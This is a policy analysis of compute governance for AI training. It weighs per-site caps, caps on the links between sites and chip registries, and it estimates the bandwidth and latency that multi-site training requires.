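The arguments about visibility also apply when training is split across several sites. Five 100-megawatt campuses are easy to find, and their owner is probably one of a dozen known companies. But this mainly helps a regulator check that each campus is within the cap. It does not show whether the campuses are training one model together. Epoch AI includes sites in its database whether or not a network joins their buildings, and its researchers often cannot tell which AI company is using a site.

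Another weakness is how the cap defines a site. Epoch AI usually treats buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one datacenter, but it sets no hard limit. A law would need a hard limit, and a developer could build its next campus just beyond it. At that distance the extra latency would be negligible, and the same staff could look after both campuses. A wider boundary would make this harder, but WhiteFiber's link already covers 83 kilometers, and Nvidia's test covered far more.

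*The Closing Window* (2026) states that limits on individual clusters stop being enough if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model across several clusters that each comply with the rules. The regime would then need further monitoring or restrictions. No one has trained such a model, but Google's multi-campus training runs suggest that the number of sites would not be the obstacle. Under a per-site cap alone, a company could build five lawful campuses and connect them with fiber, and a regulator who knew about it would have no legal ground to stop the training run.

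## The view that the links between sites must be capped too

Supporters of a link cap want to regulate the fiber between sites as well as the sites themselves. If five capped sites worked together at the 0.96 efficiency that Nvidia measured between two, a developer could do 4.8 times as much computation as one site allows. Supporters therefore argue that a per-site cap limits the size of each datacenter, but still lets a developer make a training run as large as it can afford.

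To stop extra sites from being useful, a link cap has to lower multi-site efficiency below 20% for five sites and below about 2% for 48. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. The run of 480,000 H100s in the earlier example would need 96 such clusters, so a link cap would have to hold efficiency to about 1%.

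### Whether two linked campuses count as one cluster

A government could also treat linked campuses as a single cluster, with one compute limit for all of them, instead of capping the links between them. Whether that works depends on how the law defines a cluster.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report large computing clusters to the US government. The text in the Federal Register (2023) defined such a cluster as "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" (gigabits per second), with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Two machines are "transitively" connected if a chain of fast connections leads from one to the other.

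A cluster had to meet all three conditions, so two campuses counted as two clusters, however fast the fiber between them. The threshold for computing speed corresponds to about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. A company with 40,000 at each of two linked campuses would not have had to report either campus.

The order did separately require companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the chips were. But its provision on foreign customers who rent computing power from US cloud companies repeated the co-location wording. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, that provision covered a rented training run only if the run exceeded 10^26 operations and used a co-located cluster above the speed threshold. A customer could apparently have avoided it by splitting the run between two smaller datacenters.

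The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a lasting version of the reporting rules in September 2024. Its draft in the Federal Register (2024) dropped the co-location condition but kept the network test, which treats machines as one cluster if they are "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s". Two campuses with a fast enough link would probably count as one cluster. WhiteFiber's 83-kilometer link carries about 450 times the threshold.

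The draft does not define "data center networking", so a developer could argue that the term excludes long-distance links. The bureau's request for comments refers only to "networking", which suggests that the bureau did not intend to exclude them. The draft also does not specify whether 300 Gbit/s applies to each connection or to all of them combined. If it applies to each, a developer could stay below the threshold by running many slower connections side by side.

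Neither text limited the size of a cluster or the speed of a link. Companies only had to report, and the bureau estimated that at most 15 exceeded its thresholds. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, four months after the bureau published its draft. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

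The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, uses a broader definition. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that applies to any "covered chip cluster" with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they pass any one of three tests:

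- They "are physically co-located".
- The bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They "are networked to perform workloads together".

Under the MIRI draft, two campuses would count as one cluster if the link between them were above 25 Gbit/s, or if they trained a model together over a slower link. A developer would have to fail all three of the draft's tests to avoid the rule, whereas failing any one condition was enough under the executive order.

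The draft does not cap the link either. Governments would have to place every covered cluster in a declared facility and open it to inspectors, and a separate provision would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Any large campus has far more than 16 chips and would need monitoring with or without a link. The bandwidth test matters mainly for small groups of chips kept apart to avoid registration.

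That purpose explains the choice of 25 Gbit/s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), this is slower than the connections between AI chips but faster than almost any internet connection outside a datacenter, so ordinary people would not exceed it by accident. MIRI also wanted to prevent unregistered clusters from joining to train a dangerous model, but whether 25 Gbit/s is low enough for that depends on low-communication training.

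MIRI itself found that an evader could scatter thousands of GPUs in small groups, each below the 16-chip line, and train over ordinary internet connections. The third test already prohibited this, but if one group was discovered, the evader could deny that it worked with any others. After simulating such networks, MIRI extended the treaty to cover any cluster whose accelerators have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

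A group of chips with more memory can train a larger model because it can hold a larger copy. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but about three times the memory, so they would have fallen below the original threshold. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to use five times as many groups. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of locations, and any technician might report the operation.

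### Designs that hold traffic down

Some proposals would physically slow the traffic, and the most detailed of them put the limit inside the datacenter. They divide the chips into pods, small groups with fast internal connections, and limit how fast each pod can exchange data with the outside. Data sent to another campus must first leave its pod, so the limit also applies to traffic between sites.

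**Fixed sets.** Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, proposed in 2024 to build the limit into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that such a chip could communicate at full speed with preauthorized chips in its pod, but only at a restricted rate with any others. The H100 already has fast connections within a pod, but nothing in it enforces a limit on communication outside the pod. The paper therefore rates limits inside the chip as speculative, but it rates limits on cluster size through outside equipment as feasible in the near term.

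rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests fixed sets as one way for chips to qualify for export. The exporting government would enforce the limit through its licensing rules, and the buyer could use the chips but could not combine many sets to train a large model.

Earlier US export controls are a warning about this approach. They relied heavily on a threshold for the speed of connections between chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judges in *Where the Chips Fall* that manufacturers could easily get around the threshold by understating that speed or selling chips that let the buyer adjust it later. A fixed set would need a restriction that neither the maker nor the buyer can reverse.

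Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips already in use. They would put the limit in network equipment at the edge of each pod of 128 chips, where a physical switch would allow either normal speed, such as 400 Gbit/s, or 1 Mbit/s in each direction. Inspectors from the other party to an agreement would check the switches on random visits and watch them through cameras. They would not need to see the developer's code, data or model.

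The design depends on the difference between training and inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. Training requires the exchange of gradients, while inference mostly requires text to go in and out. Scher and Thiergart derived their limit from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on groups of 128 H100s:

1. In ordinary data parallelism, a pod sends about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second.
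2. Low-communication methods might make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times rarer, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second.
3. To make even this kind of training 100 times slower, the limit has to be about 131 kilobytes per second.
4. A pod that does nothing but read users' text takes in about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second.

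A limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second lies between the last two figures. A hundredfold slowdown would stretch a 90-day run to about 25 years. Scher and Thiergart also checked pipeline parallelism between pods. Even with the traffic compressed a hundredfold, training would process text about 2,000 times more slowly than Llama's training did.

At one megabit per second, loading Llama into a pod would take 75 days, so the operator would need to switch to full speed perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheating developer could use these full-speed periods to exchange updates. At Llama's training pace, each pod would complete about 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in DiLoCo's first experiments, so the full-speed periods look tolerable if inspectors keep them short and rare.

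Hidden connections are a larger concern because researchers have trained small models over links of 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. They acknowledge that the bandwidth limit might prevent models from generating images or video.

If a government needs a limit before special switches have been manufactured, technicians could unplug the fast cables between server racks, leaving only ordinary network connections, and fit a simple device to the cable that enters each rack. A verifier could use the device to hold traffic to about 100 kilobytes (0.8 megabits) per second. A rack with the power of about 100 H100s needs roughly 20 kilobytes per second for text at typical levels of use. With preparation, the setup could probably be in place within a year.

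Such a limit is weakest against reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer declares 95% of its chips and hides the other 5%. The declared chips can generate attempts at problems, which are mostly text and fit through the limiter, while the hidden chips compute the updates. The developer still has to send new versions of the model back to the declared chips. At 100 kilobytes per second, sending even a three-gigabyte piece of a model takes more than eight hours. Developers now update the model every few minutes, but INTELLECT-2 was trained successfully with slightly outdated copies, so longer delays may be tolerable. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect interconnect limits to become less effective if developers use most of their computation to generate training data.

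A traffic shaper is a network device that keeps the average data rate on a cable below a set level. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* places one on the outside connection of each pod, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. The limit is one gigabit per second in each direction, averaged over a minute, or about 14 megabits per second per GPU. The company chose this limit to be at least twice what a pod needs for inference with many images. A third-party verifier would oversee the equipment, and two parties that distrust each other could each install its own shaper on the same cable.

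The design also includes a router that sends each request to a random pod. This disrupts pipeline training, because the output of each stage has to reach one particular pod. With 100 pods, a message would reach the right one about once in 100 attempts. To keep pods from contacting one another directly, developers would have to run web searches and other tools outside the pods.

Lucid Computing estimates that these restrictions would multiply the GPU time needed to train a 60-trillion-parameter model by at least 350. By the company's estimate, such a model would be ten times the size of Claude Fable. A single copy would need the memory of at least 36 pods. The factor depends directly on the limit, so it would fall to 35 at ten gigabits per second. Anthropic's Claude produced the underlying analysis, and Lucid Computing had not yet built or tested the system as of the design brief.

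The protection is weaker for smaller models. At the eight bytes per parameter that Lucid Computing assumes, one pod has enough memory to train a model of about 1.7 trillion parameters. Each pod could hold a complete copy, so neither the memory limit nor the random router would hinder training much. The copies would still have to exchange updates. At two bytes per parameter, an update is about 3.4 terabytes and takes 7.5 hours to leave a pod. Low-communication training could reduce that time considerably.

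| Design | Where the limit sits | Value | Who enforces it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | In the chips | Restricted rate outside the authorized set | Chipmaker and export authority | Stop buyers from combining exported chips for large training runs |
| Scher and Thiergart | Switch at the edge of a pod of 128 H100s | 1 Mbit/s each way | Inspectors from the other party | Make large training runs about 100 times slower |
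| Rack limiter | Cable into a rack of about 100 H100-equivalents | 0.8 Mbit/s | Verifier with a device on the cable | Slow training soon after an agreement |
| Lucid Computing | Traffic shaper on a pod of 72 GB200s | 1 Gbit/s each way | Third-party verifier | Deter training of models much larger than today's |

Limiting communication between pods makes a per-site cap almost redundant, because a campus of 100,000 chips with slow links between its pods cannot train a large model efficiently even by itself. Such limits therefore suit an agreement to halt all large training runs. A government that wants to allow runs as big as one capped campus, but no bigger, has to limit the links out of the campus and leave those within it unrestricted.

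### Limits per pair, per site and per accelerator

A limit on outside links can apply to each pair of sites, to each site's total traffic or to each accelerator. This choice matters as much as the size of the limit, because a fixed limit per pair gives every new site an allowance for its link to each existing site. A group of n sites has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. At 25 Gbit/s per pair, two sites could exchange 25 Gbit/s, five sites (ten pairs) a total of 250 Gbit/s, and 48 sites about 28 terabits per second.

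The extra bandwidth is useful for training. If each of n sites holds one copy of the model, each site sends 2N(n − 1)/n numbers per exchange, by the earlier formula for data parallelism, where N is the number of parameters. If every pair of sites has a direct link, a site can divide its gradients into equal parts and send each part over a different link. Each link then carries 2N/n numbers in each direction, so the exchange gets faster as the developer adds sites.

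The table shows how long one exchange between sites takes for the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, at two bytes per number. In each row, the developer divides 480,000 H100s equally among the sites. The limits apply in each direction, and the limit per accelerator would allow a site of 100,000 chips a total of 25 Gbit/s.

| Sites | H100s per site | 25 Gbit/s per pair | 25 Gbit/s per site | 0.25 Mbit/s per accelerator |
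|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96,000 | 1.7 minutes | 6.8 minutes | 7.1 minutes |
| 48 | 10,000 | 11 seconds | 8.4 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 480 | 1,000 | 1 second | 8.5 minutes | 14 hours |

A stricter per-site cap therefore weakens a per-pair limit. If a government lowers the cap from 100,000 chips to 10,000, the developer needs about ten times as many sites, and an exchange becomes almost ten times faster. Building a separate fiber route for each of the 1,128 pairs among 48 sites would be impractical, but many pairs can share the same fiber if the limit applies to traffic between two end points rather than to the capacity of each cable.

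A limit on each site's total traffic removes most of this advantage. But it gives a campus of 1,000 chips the same allowance as one of 100,000, and a developer might try to double its allowance by registering one campus as two. The MIRI draft instead adds up the bandwidth between all the machines in a group, so new sites bring no extra allowance. Scher and colleagues use that sum to decide which chips need monitoring, but a link cap could use the same method.

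If bandwidth is limited per accelerator, a developer gains nothing by splitting or relabeling sites, and data exchanges between sites slow down as the sites get smaller. The pod designs can guide the choice of limit, though they differ enormously. For a campus of 100,000 H100-equivalents, Scher and Thiergart's limits add up to about 0.8 Gbit/s, and Lucid Computing's to roughly 500 Gbit/s. To enforce either total at the edge of the campus, a verifier would have to know how many chips are inside, which satellite images cannot show.

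## The view that total chips should be counted instead of sites or links

A verifier who knows how many accelerators each campus holds can also add up the numbers and limit the total. Supporters of this approach would count all the chips an owner or a country has, wherever they are and however they are connected. Moving chips to another building or laying new fiber doesn't change a company's total.

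The forum estimate is for a run that needs 480,000 H100s for 90 days. If each site is capped at 100,000 chips, the developer can link five sites and finish in 90 days, even at the 0.96 efficiency that Nvidia measured. If the developer's total is capped at 100,000 chips, the run takes 432 days on one campus and 450 days on several. Splitting the run then doesn't shorten it, and better low-communication training can save at most the 18 days that splitting adds.

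In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan argue that low-communication methods change how developers can arrange their computing power but do not reduce the amount they need. They therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart would monitor both datacenters and chips, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that a split run is less efficient and so needs more chips in total, which makes the run harder to keep out of a registry.

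### Whose chips to count

A limit on the chips a company owns would not cover the chips it rents. In one form of this problem, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring, a developer divides a run into smaller workloads and places them with different cloud providers, none of which sees the whole. The providers might notice from the volume and destination of the data, but only if they shared information with one another. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with this.

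Regulators therefore have to count the chips a company controls as well as those it owns. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats thousands of chips under one entity's control as a single large cluster, even if the chips are in many locations. To apply that definition to rented chips, a regulator would need records of how much capacity each provider supplies to each customer. A national total would not be enough by itself, because one company could use a large part of it for a single training run.

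Kryś and colleagues also warn about training projects that have no central coordinator. Such projects would be harder to detect, and a government would have nobody it could order to stop. A company with five declared campuses presents neither problem.

### Registries and inspections

A chip registry is a central record of each chip's serial number and owner, which the owner must update when it sells or scraps the chip. The registry would also need to list each chip's model, because a limit based only on the number of chips would encourage companies to replace old chips with faster ones.

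The US government has only part of this information. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security's export records show total past shipments, not what a site holds today. The bureau requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from some approved datacenters, and could extend that rule to others.

Errors in the count could be large. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is nearly as many chips as the example run needs, though the smuggled chips were not all H100s. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to infer the total from the cases that came to light. Exported chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale gives smugglers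 an opportunity.

At a declared campus, inspectors can pick serial numbers at random from the registry and check that those chips are present. If the owner has removed 5% of the registered chips, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 63%, and inspectors need a sample of about 300 to raise it to 95%.

These figures depend on inspectors being able to recognize a genuine chip. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that equipment works, and suggest using a chip's built-in cryptographic key to verify its identity.

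They also propose asking owners to send randomly selected chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The burden would be small, since one study found that a datacenter already replaced about nine in every 2,000 chips a year because of failures. But Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that he and his colleagues had concluded that mail-in inspections are not secure enough. Of the methods they reviewed, only physical inspections and location checks based on signal delay met all their criteria. At a known campus, inspectors can avoid the dispute over mail-in security by asking to see the selected chips on the spot.

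### Checking location by signal delay

A delay-based location check works in three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, which identifies it.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

A chip that replies to a server within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometers away, given the speed of light in fiber. Timing replies to several servers can narrow down the area.

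Locating chips by network delay is too coarse to enforce a per-site cap. Moving a chip to a campus 20 kilometers away changes the round trip by at most 0.2 milliseconds, and ordinary variation in network delay can hide that. A limit on total chips does not need that precision, because moving a chip between two campuses of the same owner leaves the total unchanged. The check would show that a registered chip still exists, is running and has not left the country. If a chip stopped replying, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

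*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining these checks with a central registry. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Someone who extracted a chip's key or took over a server could falsify the result, and the method provides no information about chips in transit or storage.

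It is less clear how many existing chips could take part. Rahman warns that chips without suitable firmware cannot gain the feature later, which would leave a gap while they remain in use. Avellar and Grunewald are more hopeful because developers have built a basic version for the H100 and Nvidia is working on its own. Inspectors would have to count the remaining chips by hand, which is practical at a declared campus.

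The CSET researchers compared costs in more than ten million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks did. However, the researchers were studying exports, and the result might differ for a few campuses of 100,000 chips each, where one inspection trip covers far more chips.

Congress is considering a requirement of this kind in the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that it could meet them.

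The Chip Security Act would not create a full count of chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which applies only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The bill would leave out chips at US campuses such as Microsoft's Fairwater sites. Companies could also comply through "periodic" audits, and Rehman, who has no legal background, rightly objects that the word does not require surprise visits.

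### Rewards for whistleblowers

Employees can report things that serial numbers don't show, such as whether five campuses are training the same model. Large projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini, and the counts exclude most of the people who build and maintain the datacenters. They suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared and meet verifiers regularly in person, so that those who notice a false statement can report it safely.

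The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. According to Rahman, the Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting chip export violations. Rahman would extend the rewards to reports of unauthorized training runs.

Such programs need no new hardware, so a government could start them before it finished a registry. They work less well if a state can restrict the secret to a few loyal people or punish those who talk. Baker and colleagues also expect them to weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people know what a company is doing.

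### Rahman's comparison with bandwidth caps

In MIRI's simulation of training over the internet on small, unregistered groups of chips, Rahman found that slower links raised the cost. Rahman still recommends against capping bandwidth, and rates several measures by how effective they are and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others |
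|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Bandwidth caps and whistleblower programs have the same effectiveness ratings but differ in the burden they impose. To hinder this kind of training, a cap would have to cut household connections far below their current speeds, which Rahman considers politically unacceptable. There are also too many internet customers to audit.

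These objections do not apply to a link cap between declared campuses. Such a cap would restrict dedicated fiber that belongs to or serves a small number of companies, and households could keep their connections. Rahman's finding that slower links raise costs supports such a cap. The low rating against states is harder to dismiss, because a link cap would depend on inspectors finding the fiber, and a government that wants to cheat also controls the networks on its territory.

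### What the chips are doing

The main objection to relying on a count is that it does not show how an owner uses its chips. An owner of 500,000 H100s has 182.5 million chip-days in a year, and the example run takes 43.2 million, less than a quarter. To rule out such a run, a verifier would have to confirm that more than 76% of the owner's chip time that year went to other work.

Knowing where the chips are does not solve this. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a GPU in Singapore, for example, could be running cloud services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

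Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks:

- Confirm that the owner has described its declared uses accurately.
- Confirm that those uses follow the rules.
- Rule out undeclared uses of declared chips.
- Rule out large groups of undeclared chips.

A registry with location checks helps mainly with the last of these tasks. An owner who wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so even a perfect chip count offers little protection if nobody checks the declared campuses.

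To avoid depending on any one method, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of activity
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The sensors come closest to showing how much the counted chips are used. A verifier would use the measurements to estimate total computation, then check whether the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. Owners could add sensors to existing chips, but the estimates would be imprecise and the method still has unsolved technical problems. Security features inside today's chips are probably too easy to defeat, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The last three layers could be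 ready soonest, but their reliability is uncertain.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, does not rely on a count either. It would require continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters use their chips. If the treaty body could not get enough assurance that the chips were not doing prohibited work, the owner would have to switch them off.

A government could avoid having to check how chips are used by setting the total so low that a large training run would take years even if it used every chip. But companies also use these chips to answer customers' requests, so a limit that low would restrict those services too. Per-site caps and link caps do not limit how many chips a company can use to serve customers, which is the strongest reason to prefer them, provided that they can restrict training at all.

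### What site caps could still add

A cap on each site could limit the damage from a false registry. Satellite estimates of power would catch the largest errors in the registry, since a 100-megawatt campus cannot run several hundred thousand H100s. A government could also begin enforcing site caps while it was still registering the chips already in use.

The two measures conflict in one respect, because a strict site cap gives inspectors more sites to visit. If inspectors sample 100 chips at each campus, they check 500 chips when the example run uses five campuses, but 4,800 when a cap of 10,000 chips per site spreads the run over 48.

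## How much bandwidth and latency ordinary multi-site training needs

A cap on the data rate between sites prevents them from training a model together only if it is below the rate the training needs. That rate is simple to calculate for synchronous data parallelism, in which the sites exchange gradients at every step. Methods that exchange less data can use slower links.

### The exchange between sites

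The exchange is an operation called an all-reduce. Every site starts with its own gradients and ends with the sum of everyone's. In the crudest version, each site sends all its gradients to every other site, so a group of four sends three full copies from each. Avesani and colleagues describe the more economical method that most software uses. With four sites, it works as follows:

1. Each site cuts its gradients into quarters and takes charge of one quarter.
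2. The sites pass the quarters along and add them up, until each site holds the complete total for the quarter in its charge. Engineers call this stage the reduce-scatter.
3. Each finished quarter then travels to the other three sites. This is the all-gather.

Each of the four sites sends data equal to three quarters of the size of the gradients in the second step and the same amount in the third, for a total of 1.5 times the size of the gradients. With n sites, each site sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradients, which is 1 times for two sites and approaches 2 times as n grows.

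Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that n sites need at least 2(n − 1) messages to add up any one number in the gradients and share the result, an average of 2(n − 1)/n per site. It takes at least n − 1 messages before any site has the full sum, and the other n − 1 sites must then each receive it. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) cites a theorem with the same minimum.

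Network equipment can reduce traffic below this minimum by adding up gradients on the way. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) proposes doing this with programmable chips at the edge of a wide-area network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that it could cut traffic by about half, though two sites would see no reduction because their factor is already 1.

### The bandwidth formula

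The bandwidth each site needs is the size of the exchange divided by the time available for it:

**bandwidth = parameters × bits per parameter × 2(n − 1)/n ÷ time available**

The result is the total rate at which a site must send data across all its links, and the site must receive data at the same rate.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model from December 2024, is a useful example because its developer published the details. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that it has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 55 days, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Epoch AI puts its largest batch at 63 million tokens. If every batch had been that size, the run would have taken about 235,000 steps of 20 seconds each. Two sites with 2,048 chips each could do a step in 10 seconds.

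At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients take up 10.7 terabits. Two sites therefore need

671 billion × 16 × 1 ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 1.07 terabits per second (Tbit/s)

in each direction. This is small next to the 20 to 60 Tbit/s that Patel and colleagues give for a typical pair of strands.

At 25 Gbit/s, the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, the same exchange takes 429 seconds. A single site with no link would finish the whole step in 20 seconds. The table varies one assumption at a time.

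| Case | Bandwidth per site, each way | Exchange at 25 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Two sites, 16 bits, 10-second steps | 1.07 Tbit/s | 7.2 minutes |
| 1-second steps | 10.7 Tbit/s | 7.2 minutes |
| 20-second steps | 0.54 Tbit/s | 7.2 minutes |
| 8 bits per parameter | 0.54 Tbit/s | 3.6 minutes |
| 32 bits per parameter | 2.15 Tbit/s | 14.3 minutes |
| Five sites | 1.72 Tbit/s | 11.5 minutes |
| 48 sites | 2.10 Tbit/s | 14.0 minutes |

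The table keeps the step at 10 seconds, which is the only reason the number of sites seems to have little effect on the bandwidth each one needs. If each new site adds another 2,048 chips, five sites finish a step in four seconds and each needs 4.3 Tbit/s.

Model size matters less than one might expect. Doubling the parameters doubles the gradients, but it also doubles the arithmetic, so the same chips take twice as long over a step and the required bandwidth stays the same. Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter that the model uses for that token. The formula can therefore be rewritten without the size of the model:

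**bandwidth = bits per parameter × 2(n − 1)/n × (total ÷ active parameters) × operations per second ÷ (6 × tokens per batch)**

The forum estimate is for a run on 480,000 H100s split among five sites. At 40% utilization, the chips perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations per second. With a batch of 63 million tokens, each site needs about 13 Tbit/s if the model uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but the sites have to exchange gradients for all 671 billion. A model with the same ratio of total to active parameters would need about 236 Tbit/s per site, or roughly four to 12 pairs of fiber strands at typical speeds.

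### Computing while the data travels

The figure of 1.07 Tbit/s assumes that the chips keep computing throughout the 10-second exchange. If they had to stop, they would compute for 10 seconds and then wait for 10, so multi-site efficiency would be 50% and the two sites together would achieve no more than one site alone.

The backward pass starts at the model's last layer, so the software can send that layer's gradients while the chips work on earlier layers. In Avesani and colleagues' timings, the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass, which leaves up to two thirds of a step for the exchange.

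Less time is available for the exchange when a chip processes its share of the batch in several portions and adds up the gradients. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) points out that a layer's gradients are complete only after the last portion. With 16 portions, the final backward pass lasts about 0.4 seconds of a 10-second step, and completing the entire exchange in that time would require 26 Tbit/s. The developer can gain some time by running the all-gather during the next forward pass, since a layer's new parameters aren't needed until that pass reaches the layer.

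Meta uses this kind of overlap at large scale. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training on a network that joins several nearby datacenter buildings. Each copy of the model stays inside one building, and the buildings exchange gradients during the backward pass. A step takes about 20 seconds on average, so the step times in the DeepSeek example are realistic for much larger clusters too.

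A regulator should assume that communication overlaps perfectly with computation, because that is the best a developer could achieve. Even then, linking sites isn't worthwhile if exchanging data between them takes longer than one site would need for the whole training step. For sites of 2,048 chips training DeepSeek-V3, this is the case below 0.54 Tbit/s with two sites and below 0.86 Tbit/s with five. A cap of 25 Gbit/s per site is less than a twentieth of either figure, so it would make ordinary synchronous training across these sites pointless.

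### Why a larger batch is only a partial remedy

A developer facing a link cap could enlarge the batch. Each step would take longer, so the sites would exchange gradients less often, while the volume per exchange would stay the same. The gradients from a batch are an estimate of the best direction in which to move the parameters, and more text makes that estimate more precise. But beyond the "critical batch size", the extra precision does little to help the model learn.

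Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier work for the progress made in one step:

**progress = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)**

When the batch is well below the critical size, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step. At the critical size, each step makes half the maximum progress, so a larger batch can at most double the progress per step.

Suppose DeepSeek-V3's critical batch size was 63 million tokens. To keep its chips busy for the 429 seconds that an exchange takes at 25 Gbit/s, the developer would need a batch 43 times larger, or 2.7 billion tokens. Each step would make only about twice as much progress as a step at the critical size, so the run would still need about 120,000 steps. It would take about 600 days, compared with 55 on a single site.

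The critical batch size grows with the scale of training, though researchers disagree about how fast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it rises with the sixth root of training compute and cite another estimate close to the cube root. Under these estimates, a run with 100 times the compute could use a batch two to five times as large. To finish in the same time, it would need 100 times as many operations per second. Its sites would therefore need roughly 20 to 50 times the bandwidth, so a fixed cap on bandwidth between sites would hinder ordinary training more as runs grew.

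### Latency

Extra fiber does not make a signal arrive sooner. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so 1,000 kilometers takes

1,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.005 seconds, or 5 milliseconds one way.

Real links are slower. Nvidia's had a round trip of 21 milliseconds over about that distance, against a theoretical 10.

In data parallelism, this delay occurs once per step. Even if the reduce-scatter and the all-gather each need a separate trip, the total is 10 milliseconds, or 0.1% of a 10-second step. For two sites on opposite sides of the Earth, 20,000 kilometers apart, the delay would be 2% of the step. A rule requiring a minimum distance between capped sites would therefore do little to stop a developer from linking them.

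Tensor parallelism incurs the delay hundreds of times for each portion of the batch. Avesani and colleagues count four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a model with 100 layers needs 400. At 5 milliseconds each, they add two seconds per portion, or 32 seconds to a step with 16 portions. The chips cannot do much else in the meantime, because the next calculation depends on the result.

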